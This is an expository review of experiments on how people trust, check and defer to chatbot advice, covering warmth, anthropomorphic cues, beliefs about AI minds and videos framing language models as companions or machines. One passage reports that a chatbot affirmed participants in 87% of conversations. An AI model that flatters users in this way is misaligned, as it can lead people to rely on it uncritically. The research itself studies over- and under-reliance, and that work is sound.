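The forecasting experiments of 2015 suggested that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. A machine that seems human might therefore keep people's trust for longer. In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments. A computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisors fell less, particularly when there was more uncertainty. The differences largely disappeared when the advisors tried to repair trust the way a person would.

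One possible reason is that people expect humans to make mistakes, and so are more tolerant of errors from anything that resembles a human. They could do this without thinking that an avatar is more intelligent than a computer. This tolerance would help people keep listening to a good advisor after an occasional error, but here the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it risked relying on it too much.

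Later research has not always found the same effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and then made a final decision. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for the four advisors, but there was little evidence that any of them was protected from the loss of trust. Human-like behaviour may even reduce trust. In a study described by George Mason University, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, rose when an expressive robot broke social expectations. Higher levels were associated with declining trust and less willingness to follow the robot's advice. Ayaz, de Visser and Krueger, who worked on the study, caution that it tested only young men and one robot design.

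In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) had participants work towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human, whose advice they could adopt. Participants reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was.

This makes sense if people use appearance when they rate a machine but look for evidence of reliability when they have to act. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* makes this argument and predicts that people will rate a humanoid robot as more trustworthy than a disembodied camera eye, but won't use its advice any more accurately, because they can't judge from its appearance how often it is right.

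People can also defer heavily to a machine even when its appearance has little effect on them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated life-or-death decisions and often reversed them when a robot disagreed, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and its advice was random. Human-like social behaviour modestly increased their trust, largely regardless of whether the robot looked human.

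### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied human-likeness in a situation closer to everyday chatbot use. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them an answer to each from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the questions the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random. For example, some participants saw it correctly name Colombia as the South American country with the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil, while others saw it name Venezuela.

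Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers randomly gave each participant a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers had the same content but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated its warmth 5.66 out of 7, but even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, at 4.78.

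Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages.

A warm tone may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot. People with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer when it was wrong, and about 1.9 times the odds when it was right. Only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more often in general, which would also reduce under-reliance. The evidence for any effect is fairly weak, because it was not significant when the researchers analysed right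 and wrong answers together.

Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, four of them as a negative. Participants who didn't mention warmth may have been unaware of its influence, or they may have noticed the tone and ignored it. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left rather than install the browser extension. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants gave no first answer, so a switch rate or RAIR can't be calculated.

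*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a follow-up by the same researchers with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants were told about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and first decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, and participants decided again. Of those who had approved the budget, between 54% and 60% now rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. The assistant's warmth made no detectable difference to these decisions.

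Warmth did reduce the assistant's effect on participants' confidence in the experts. The neutral assistant lowered this confidence by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an assistant that was warm but otherwise the same. Warmth did not have this effect when the assistant also used analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, but that combination was no more persuasive than the neutral version. The budget question had no right answer, so the switches show that the assistant influenced participants, but not whether they relied on it too much or too little. Every participant talked to an assistant, so some might have changed their minds without one, although only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget went on to approve it.

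### Questions that seem too hard for a chatbot

The most relevant result in *The Decision to Verify* is that participants were much less likely to have chosen the chatbot's answer when they rated a question as more difficult for the chatbot, whether its answer was right or wrong. They gave these ratings after each question, on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the chatbot was right, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher (about two points) was associated with 79% lower odds of agreement. That would reduce an 80% chance of accepting a right answer to about 46%. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds were 85% lower. People who doubted the chatbot therefore accepted fewer of its errors but also rejected many of its correct answers. Overall, people who gave higher difficulty ratings were slightly less accurate, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the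 same doubts would probably have reduced their accuracy further.

This is unusually direct evidence that a belief about a model's capacity can lead to under-reliance, because Yazan and colleagues measured the belief and the decision for the same question and knew whether the chatbot was right. High difficulty ratings also went with rejecting right answers, so the ratings didn't only reflect an ability to spot wrong ones. Participants were also not very good at judging difficulty. The researchers found that the hardest of the six questions for chatbots was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but participants rated it the second easiest.

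The experiment still can't establish that the belief caused the rejection, because participants rated the difficulty after choosing their answer. Some might have rejected the chatbot's answer and then justified their choice by rating the question as difficult. Others might have found a website that disagreed with the chatbot and concluded that the question was too hard for it. People who gave higher difficulty ratings were more likely to have visited ordinary websites, but they may have already doubted the chatbot or started doubting it after they checked.

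The rating also measures a narrower belief than a folk theory. Someone with the pattern-matcher view might expect a chatbot to know a common fact because the fact appears in so many texts, and someone with the reasoner view might still think a question about plant biodiversity is beyond it. Yazan and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought a chatbot was.

To test for a causal effect, researchers have to influence people's view of a model before those people decide whether to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams. Participants first saw the tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.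 Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so seeing more errors made people less willing to rely on the tool.

Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams did not significantly affect the bids. Yet errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did. This is another case in which a stated belief changed without a detectable change in behaviour. However, the bids measure whether people would use a tool at all, and someone willing to use one may still reject its answer when it contradicts them.

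### Separating surface cues from beliefs about minds

Suppose a warm tone makes people agree with a chatbot more often. They might think that a chatbot that writes like a friendly person also understands the question better (intelligence attribution). They might think it has feelings and be reluctant to contradict it (experience attribution). Or the tone might put them in a good mood without changing their beliefs about the chatbot. All three explanations predict the same rise in agreement, so we can't tell which is right from an experiment that changes only the tone.

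Measuring the beliefs helps if researchers measure both kinds. Waytz and colleagues asked four questions about the car's mind, mainly about its intelligence. Even the question about what the car could "feel" referred to its surroundings, and the researchers did not ask whether Iris could be afraid or enjoy the drive. If people stayed calm because the voice also made them think Iris had emotions, the researchers would not have known.

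A surface cue may also change neither belief. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, report that simple human-like cues did not make people see an automated agent as more human or trust it more. A result like this can't show that beliefs about a machine's mind don't matter, because the cues didn't change those beliefs.

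Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, measured a wider range of beliefs. In their main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, wrote informally and was warm and sociable. Participants rated it higher than the most machine-like version on seven of ten attributes, including feelings and empathy, but not significantly higher on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

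Participants then played a game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions. This fits the idea that people trust a machine because of what they think it can do, and the human-like features had not changed how capable participants thought the chatbot was. But the intelligence ratings may have had little room to rise, since 90% of people in an earlier study by the same team had already rated a chatbot as intelligent or somewhat intelligent. The game also didn't test whether people would give up an answer because the chatbot disagreed. Exploratory analyses suggest that the effect on stated trust varied by country, with human-like features increasing it among Brazilian participants and some of those features reducing it among Japanese participants.

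In the flood-barrier experiment, people with more trust in the assistant's competence were more likely to side with it against the experts, while emotional trust did not significantly predict their decisions. This also suggests that perceived ability matters more than warmth. But Yazan and colleagues measured both kinds of trust after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just sided with it. A better test would keep the chatbot's name, tone and answers the same, and vary only what researchers tell people about its abilities or feelings before it disagrees with them.

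## ChatGPT contradicts people in a population quiz

Colombatto and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether beliefs about a model's mind affect what people do when it disagrees with them. They had people both rate ChatGPT's mental capacities and answer quiz questions on which ChatGPT seemed to contradict them. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence changed their answers more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience changed them somewhat less often. It is unclear whether people who rated ChatGPT as intelligent thought it could reason or simply expected it to be right.

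### The questions and the ratings

In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited 500 US adults online, with a mix of ages and genders that matched the census, and analysed the answers of 410. Most of the other 90 had failed occasional checks on whether they remembered ChatGPT's latest answer, so the results describe people who paid attention to the advice.

Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Someone who thought Colombia had more people than Germany might then read that ChatGPT's choice was Germany, and could press a key to change their answer. The advice included no reasons or confidence level. Participants never learned which answers were right.

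The researchers took the advice they attributed to ChatGPT from ten people who had answered the questions in an earlier experiment, and showed each participant one person's answers. This let them control the advice, and made "ChatGPT" about as good at the quiz as the participants. The participants had no way of knowing this. The introduction they read described ChatGPT as a language model that had gained attention for its detailed and articulate responses.

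About half of the participants rated ChatGPT before the quiz and the rest afterwards. They first answered the consciousness question from the researchers' 2024 survey, on a scale from 1 (clearly no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly some). They then rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten concerned experience: admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment. A principal component analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, confirmed that the answers fell into these two groups.

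Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The average for consciousness was 22, but 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

### Which beliefs went with switching

ChatGPT's advice conflicted with a participant's first answer on 38.57% of questions, or about 15 of the 40. Participants switched to ChatGPT's answer in 58.30% of these disagreements, about nine times each.

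The researchers used a regression to estimate how participants' switch rates varied with each kind of rating while holding the other constant. The coefficient for intelligence was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), so among people who gave the same experience ratings, those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher had switch rates about 3 percentage points higher on average. The evidence for this relationship is good, but the effect is fairly small, although Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship strong. A participant who rated ChatGPT's intelligence one standard deviation (25 points) higher would have switched about one more time in the whole quiz.

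The coefficient for experience was −1.04, so people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling switched less. This effect looks larger than the one for intelligence but is much less precise. The confidence interval runs from −2.04 to −0.04, so the true effect could be twice as large or almost zero. The regression also included the product of the two ratings, so the coefficient appears to apply to someone who credits ChatGPT with almost no intelligence. For a person with an average intelligence rating, the published coefficients imply that the switch rate falls by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the experience rating. Few people gave ChatGPT high experience ratings, so the estimate also depends heavily on a minority of participants.

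Ratings of consciousness had a correlation of −.10 with the switch rate, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one, which is strong evidence against the worry that people defer to a chatbot because they think it is conscious. But the data were only about twice as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one in either direction, so the experiment doesn't establish that seeing ChatGPT as conscious makes people resist it.

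The result may be weak partly because consciousness ratings rose with both experience and intelligence ratings, which had opposite relationships with switching. A study that measured only how conscious or humanlike ChatGPT seemed could have concluded that beliefs about its mind make no difference to switching.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so doubt its facts. They add that the capacity for emotion might matter more, and intelligence less, for advice about relationships or mental health. People who used companion apps such as Replika more often also gave higher consciousness ratings and switched answers less often. The negative link between seeing ChatGPT as capable of experience and switching answers could therefore partly reflect other differences between people who use these apps and people who don't.

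### Stated trust and switching

At the end of the experiment, participants reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task and in general. Trust on the task correlated with the switch rate at .58, and general trust correlated with it at .41. However, participants may have based their answers partly on how often they had just followed the advice.

People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of .25), but they did not switch more often. Someone might trust ChatGPT as a confidant without trusting its knowledge of geography. This would explain why consciousness ratings had a correlation of only .11 with trust on the countries task, a result that was inconclusive in the Bayesian analysis. Part of the gap between stated trust and behaviour may therefore come from asking about trust in general but observing behaviour on one narrow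 task.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, showed 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle as promised or to a stranger who would pay more. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher more reliable than the model, and more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but the advice influenced their judgments equally whichever source they were told it came from.

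In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by nearly one standard deviation. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

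This is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because the chatbot and the human advisors gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the human advisors' was £35.90. Someone who trusts one advisor more than another has no reason to act differently if both recommend the same thing. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. The population quiz is better evidence of whether people heed advice, because it recorded what they did each time the advice contradicted them.

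### Switching without improving

The participants' first answers were right 62.70% of the time, and the advice was right 62.48%. Participants switched about nine times each and finished with 63.08% right, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. People who switched more could not expect to do better, because the participant was right in about half of the disagreements.

These averages imply that participants switched in about 60% of disagreements when the advice was right and about 57% when it was wrong, which gives a rough RAIR of 0.60 and RSR of 0.43. People who saw ChatGPT as intelligent were more willing to switch, but participants as a group could barely tell right advice from wrong.

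The link between intelligence ratings and switching could mean more over-reliance or less under-reliance, depending on how good the advice is. The real ChatGPT would probably have answered correctly that Germany has more people than Colombia, and participants had good reason to expect it to be better at such questions than they were. If the advice had been right in nine out of ten disagreements, each extra switch would have added 0.8 right answers on average, and participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence lowest would have missed the most right answers.

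Participants did not notice that the advice was mediocre. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice did not switch significantly more often. The average switch rate was 57% in the first half of the quiz and 60% in the second, so seeing more of the advice didn't make people more sceptical of it. Intelligence ratings were also unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, even among people who gave them after the quiz. Participants weren't told the right answers, so they had little basis for judging the advice except what they already believed about ChatGPT.

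The researchers measured these beliefs but did not change them, so the link may not be causal. People who switched often might have rated ChatGPT as intelligent afterwards to make sense of their own behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues found that average ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after the quiz, so a general shift is unlikely. But the average would also stay the same if frequent switchers raised their ratings and others lowered theirs. Some other difference between people could also produce the link. Someone who feels ignorant about geography may be impressed by anything that seems to know it, and quick to give up their own answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to watch videos that changed their beliefs.

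The quiz is also much simpler than many of the disagreements people have with chatbots. ChatGPT objected only by naming a country, without giving an argument that participants could assess or warning them of any consequences of ignoring it, and a wrong answer about Colombia did them no harm. This simplicity is useful for studying beliefs because differences in switching could not come from differences in how well ChatGPT argued.

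### Intelligence or expected accuracy

The intelligence score measures more than the reasoner view. Reasoning was only one of the ten capacities it covered, and those most closely associated with the score included memory, knowing and communication. Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks up answers in a database could rate its memory and knowledge highly without believing that it reasons. This person would also have a good reason to switch, since the quiz asked for facts that can be looked up. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may take capacities such as knowledge and memory as signs that a system is reliable and accurate.

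People who simply expect ChatGPT to be right might therefore rate it as more intelligent and also switch more often. To see how expected accuracy could produce switching without any belief about minds, suppose a participant is 60% sure that Colombia has more people than Germany and expects ChatGPT to be right 90% of the time. If we treat the two judgments as independent, a disagreement can arise in two ways:

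participant wrong and ChatGPT right: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

participant right and ChatGPT wrong: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

When they disagree, the chance that ChatGPT is right is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, so the participant should switch. If the same person expected ChatGPT to be right only 55% of the time, the chance would be about 45%, and they should keep their answer. It makes sense for people to switch whenever they think the advisor is more likely to be right than they are. The same calculation applies whether they think of ChatGPT as a database, a text predictor or a mind.

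*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) provides evidence that expected accuracy can also change the mental states people attribute to a machine. In most of the seven experiments, participants watched a person or a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed in each. The researchers made both equally accurate and fast, so any difference in the ratings came from participants' assumptions about people and machines.

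| Task and description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine (0 to 100) | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern: robot with human-like behaviour | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern: robot with faster, more regular responses | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a faint pattern: computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with more or fewer people: computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
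| Naming the emotion on a face: computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

Participants thought the machine was more confident than a person at finding patterns and, by a smaller margin, at answering the same kind of population question that ChatGPT supposedly gave advice on. They also rated it as more competent and trustworthy on these tasks. There was no overall difference in confidence on the more subjective task of naming emotions. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that participants expected machines to be more accurate than people at the objective tasks but not at reading faces, and judged their confidence accordingly.

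The researchers tested this by changing what participants expected of the algorithms. Participants first watched two algorithms look for patterns and saw whether each choice was right. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both right 65% of the time and stopped showing the results. Participants still thought the previously more accurate algorithm was more confident (59 compared with 55), and later rated it as more competent and trustworthy. The difference in confidence is small, but the earlier records clearly caused it, because the algorithms differed in no other way.

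Confidence was not among the 20 mental states that participants rated for ChatGPT, so this experiment doesn't prove that expecting ChatGPT to be accurate raised its intelligence ratings. But it does show that people can attribute a mental state to a machine because they think it is accurate, without first forming a view of its mind. High intelligence ratings in the population quiz could have arisen the same way.

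Another of the seven experiments measured decisions. Fifty-two people looked for the faint pattern themselves, saw what "another participant" or "a computer algorithm" had chosen, and could then change their answer. They switched in 29.51% of disagreements, about half the rate in the population quiz. They switched more often for the algorithm than for the person, although both were equally accurate. They also rated the algorithm as more trustworthy, and these ratings correlated with advice-taking at about .50. So there was no gap between stated trust and behaviour when both concerned the same task.

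Participants in this experiment also switched more often when their first choice was wrong, with about 2.7 times the odds. The population quiz showed hardly any such difference. People looking for a faint pattern may be able to tell when they are guessing, while people who are wrong about a country's population may feel quite sure. The experiments differed in other ways too. For example, participants looking for patterns saw a running accuracy score after every 11 choices, and their advisor was not ChatGPT.

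Jones and colleagues changed how accurate people expected an assistant to be and then measured switching, which none of these experiments did. In this part of their research, the assistant gave hints instead of holding conversations. It told participants that a particular answer was correct without giving a reason, much like the advice in the population quiz. As with the conversations, the assistant's record mattered only when participants received feedback. With feedback, 25% gave up a right answer in the final round when the assistant had always been right before, compared with 6% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The hints were worded the same way throughout, so the assistant's arguments cannot explain the difference. These results also help to explain why people in the population quiz kept following mediocre advice.

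Beliefs about how a model works could still matter by changing how accurate people expect it to be, and Colombatto and Fleming suspect that this is the main way they do. For example, people may expect an answer reached by logic to be right more often than one reached by intuition. A person with the reasoner view might switch because reasoning seems likely to produce the right answer. If so, a person with the database theory who expected the same accuracy would switch just as often. Asking participants how many of the 40 questions they expected ChatGPT to get right would have helped show whether intelligence ratings predict anything beyond this expectation.

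Expected accuracy can't explain every case in which people follow a model. In a second experiment, Landes and colleagues had 490 people ask for advice from a chatbot that gave either useful or absurd answers. It advised one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the absurd chatbot −33 and the useful one 38. Both groups then saw the same advice about a moral dilemma they had already judged, and it changed their judgments by about the same amount. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so people couldn't expect a chatbot to score well on them. The advice also contained four sentences of argument that participants could judge for themselves, whereas people taking the population quiz saw only the name of a country.

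## Three videos that present language models as machines, tools or companions

The population quiz could not show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people switch, because the researchers measured participants' beliefs without changing them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen and colleagues tried to change such beliefs by randomly assigning people to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. They then measured what people believed about the models and, in a second study, how often people agreed with a model's answers.

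A video presenting language models as companions led people to credit the models with more of a mind, but not to agree with them noticeably more often. A video explaining how the models work did not change beliefs in this way, but it made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

### Dennett's three stances

The videos draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain and predict what a complex system does. Someone who takes the physical stance looks at the physical causes inside the system, such as the currents in a chess computer's chips. Someone who takes the design stance asks what the system is for, and expects a chess program to find strong moves because programmers built it to do so. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as an agent with beliefs and aims, and expects the chess program to move its queen because it has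 noticed a threat and wants to keep the piece. A person can take all three stances towards the same system.

Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator, similar graphics and a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text. Each also had one section of its own.

The machine video takes the physical stance. The narrator explains next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The model uses a mechanism called attention to find clues in the context, such as "summer", and then chooses one of the most probable next words, perhaps "beach" or "mountains". Because this choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

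This is a fair description of next-word prediction, but it isn't the pattern-matcher view, because the narrator never denies that the models think. He asks viewers how they would finish the sentence themselves and adds that attention in a language model works similarly. A viewer could easily come away believing that the models reason.

The tool video takes the design stance. It lists uses, such as summarising text and practising for interviews, and gives tips for getting good results. The companion video takes the intentional stance. It shows the model as a robot, while the other two show a labelled box. The narrator says talking to a model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and calls the models "social and intelligent beings". Dennett's intentional stance involves only beliefs and aims, so this video goes well beyond it. None of the three presents a model as something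 that reasons but has no feelings, so the experiment doesn't test the reasoner view on its own.

### What people believed after watching

In the first study, conducted in November 2024, 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI rated how capable language models were of each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

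The ratings fell into three groups.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as feeling happy | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The first two groups only roughly match intelligence attribution and experience attribution. "Reasoning about things" belonged with "doing computations" in the cognitive group, while "having thoughts" and "holding beliefs" belonged with the emotional capacities. Many people seem willing to accept that a model reasons while doubting that it has thoughts. A high cognitive rating may therefore mean little more than that the rater thinks the model processes information well.

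The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings were above the midpoint and could have fallen. Learning that a model works by predicting the next word evidently did not persuade people that it can't reason, know or remember things. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models overall, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.48 for people who watched nothing, and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

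Participants reported the most trust in the models' outputs after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and the least after the companion video (4.31). People who had just heard that the models were intelligent and caring rated them as more intelligent, yet trusted their outputs less than people who had learned how to use them. In the population quiz, intelligence ratings might have reflected how accurate people expected ChatGPT to be. The video results suggest that people can rate a model as more intelligent without expecting it to be more accurate, at least when a message about friendship raises the intelligence ratings.

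The researchers repeated part of the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities. The companion video raised the ratings again. Cognitive ratings were lower overall than for the same ten capacities nine months earlier (5.22 compared with 5.58). People may have become more sceptical as they got to know the technology, but the researchers had also changed how they chose participants. In the first study, they excluded people who claimed more than basic knowledge of AI. In the second, they excluded people who used language models more than twice a week.

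### Agreement with a model called Theta

In the second study, participants also answered eight factual questions, a task that Chen and colleagues adapted from research by Kim and colleagues. Each question had two possible answers and came with a response of about 100 words from Theta, a fictional language model. GPT-4o actually wrote the responses.

Theta answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. Half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones contained a contradiction. In one version, for example, it correctly said that people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. It then said that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, and went on to describe the companies that take divers to see it.

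The videos made no detectable difference to how often people chose Theta's answer. Agreement was 75.8% among people who had watched no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

Beliefs about a model's mind may still matter. As in the population quiz, people who credited language models with more cognitive capacity followed the advice more often, while emotional ratings made no detectable difference. For each extra point on the seven-point cognitive scale, the odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18% higher. In the first study, the companion video had raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the relationship is causal, an increase of that size would raise agreement from 75.8% to a little over 77%. The margin of error for each group was about 5 percentage points, so the study could not have detected such a small change.

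The companion video's influence may also have worn off as people read Theta's answers. Among those who watched it, cognitive ratings averaged 5.83 for people who gave them before the questions and 5.41 for people who gave them afterwards. Ratings in the tool group showed a similar difference. Half of the answers contradicted themselves, so participants had seen good evidence that a language model can reason badly.

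### Answers that contradict themselves

The machine video did affect what people did when Theta contradicted itself.

| Share who chose Theta's answer | Consistent response | Response with a contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85.15% | 62.33% | 22.8 points |
| Participants who watched the machine video | 87.26% | 57.05% | 30.2 points |

Everyone relied less on contradictory responses, but the drop was larger after the machine video. A contradiction reduced the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 65% among people who had watched no video, and by about 81% among those who had watched the machine video.

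People who watched the video accepted slightly more of the consistent responses than average, so it doesn't seem to have simply lowered their trust in language models. A better explanation is that it made them check what they were reading more carefully, or take contradictions more seriously. Someone who has just learned that a model picks each word partly at random may be less surprised when it contradicts itself, and less inclined to assume that the contradiction makes sense somehow.

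A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but it comes from a single experiment. The researchers also found no sign that the machine video changed how much of a mind people thought the models had. If a belief caused the difference, it was probably one they did not measure, about the kinds of mistakes language models make.

More careful checking did not make people more accurate. Participants got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself, because contradictions were just as common in its right answers as in its wrong ones. Someone who noticed the supposed diving ban at Port Royal and rejected Theta's answer would have given up a right answer, which is under-reliance. If contradictions signal errors in a real model's answers, the same caution would help people avoid over-reliance, though not on wrong answers that are consistent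 throughout.

Participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, which is the study's main limitation for judging whether people heed a model. Some who agreed with Theta would have chosen the same answer anyway, and nobody had to change an answer they had already given. The study therefore measures agreement, and we can't calculate a switch rate or RAIR from it.

Participants also failed to tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with it 70.70% of the time when it was right and 79.72% of the time when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer, and they suspect that many participants already believed the wrong answer. That would explain why participants did slightly worse than chance.

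### Changing the words and changing the claims

Messages about AI do not always change what people believe about it. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people read news stories that described language models in either human-like or computational terms. The framing had no effect on the mental capacities people credited to the models. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking below that of adults but above that of infants, animals and robots. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all of these except robots.

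Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found much the same for opinions about AI. They gave people seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, varying the wording but not the substance. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

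Before and after the reading, the researchers asked people for their views on topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it. The human-like wording had little or no effect on the views of the 718 people who read one of these versions and passed a reading test. A separate group of 97 people who read articles about the dangers of AI did change their views, so the method could detect a change.

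Hou and colleagues' two versions made the same claims in different words, whereas the companion video made claims that the other videos did not, such as that language models develop empathy and understand people. This may be why the video changed beliefs and human-like wording did not. People seem to revise their view of a model when somebody tells them something new about it, while a writer's choice between "think" and "process" seems to have little effect. Neither Stone's result nor Hou and colleagues' concerns decisions, so they can't show whether wording affects how people respond when a model disagrees with them. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether human-like language has an effect over months or years of exposure.

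### Earlier experiments with metaphors and motives

Researchers were changing people's expectations of chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with a travel bot. They told some participants it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The replies actually came from human operators who did not know which description the participant had read.

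Before using the bots, people expected those described as less competent to be harder to use, rating them 2.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 for those described as more competent. Afterwards, they rated the supposedly less competent bots higher (4.02 compared with 3.58) and were more willing to use them again. People apparently judged the same service against what they had expected of it. This resembles the idea that a machine's errors stand out because people expect it to be nearly perfect, and it suggests that describing a model as an expert could make people less forgiving of its mistakes. However, in a separate study, people were much less interested in trying a bot described as less competent.

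The descriptions had less effect on what people did. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used. People did write more to bots with a warm description, such as the toddler or the trained professional, and spent about four minutes longer with them. But the task was to choose flights and a hotel, and the operators had no reason to tell participants they were wrong.

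In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of the first group believed what they were told, compared with 79% of the second and 44% of the third.

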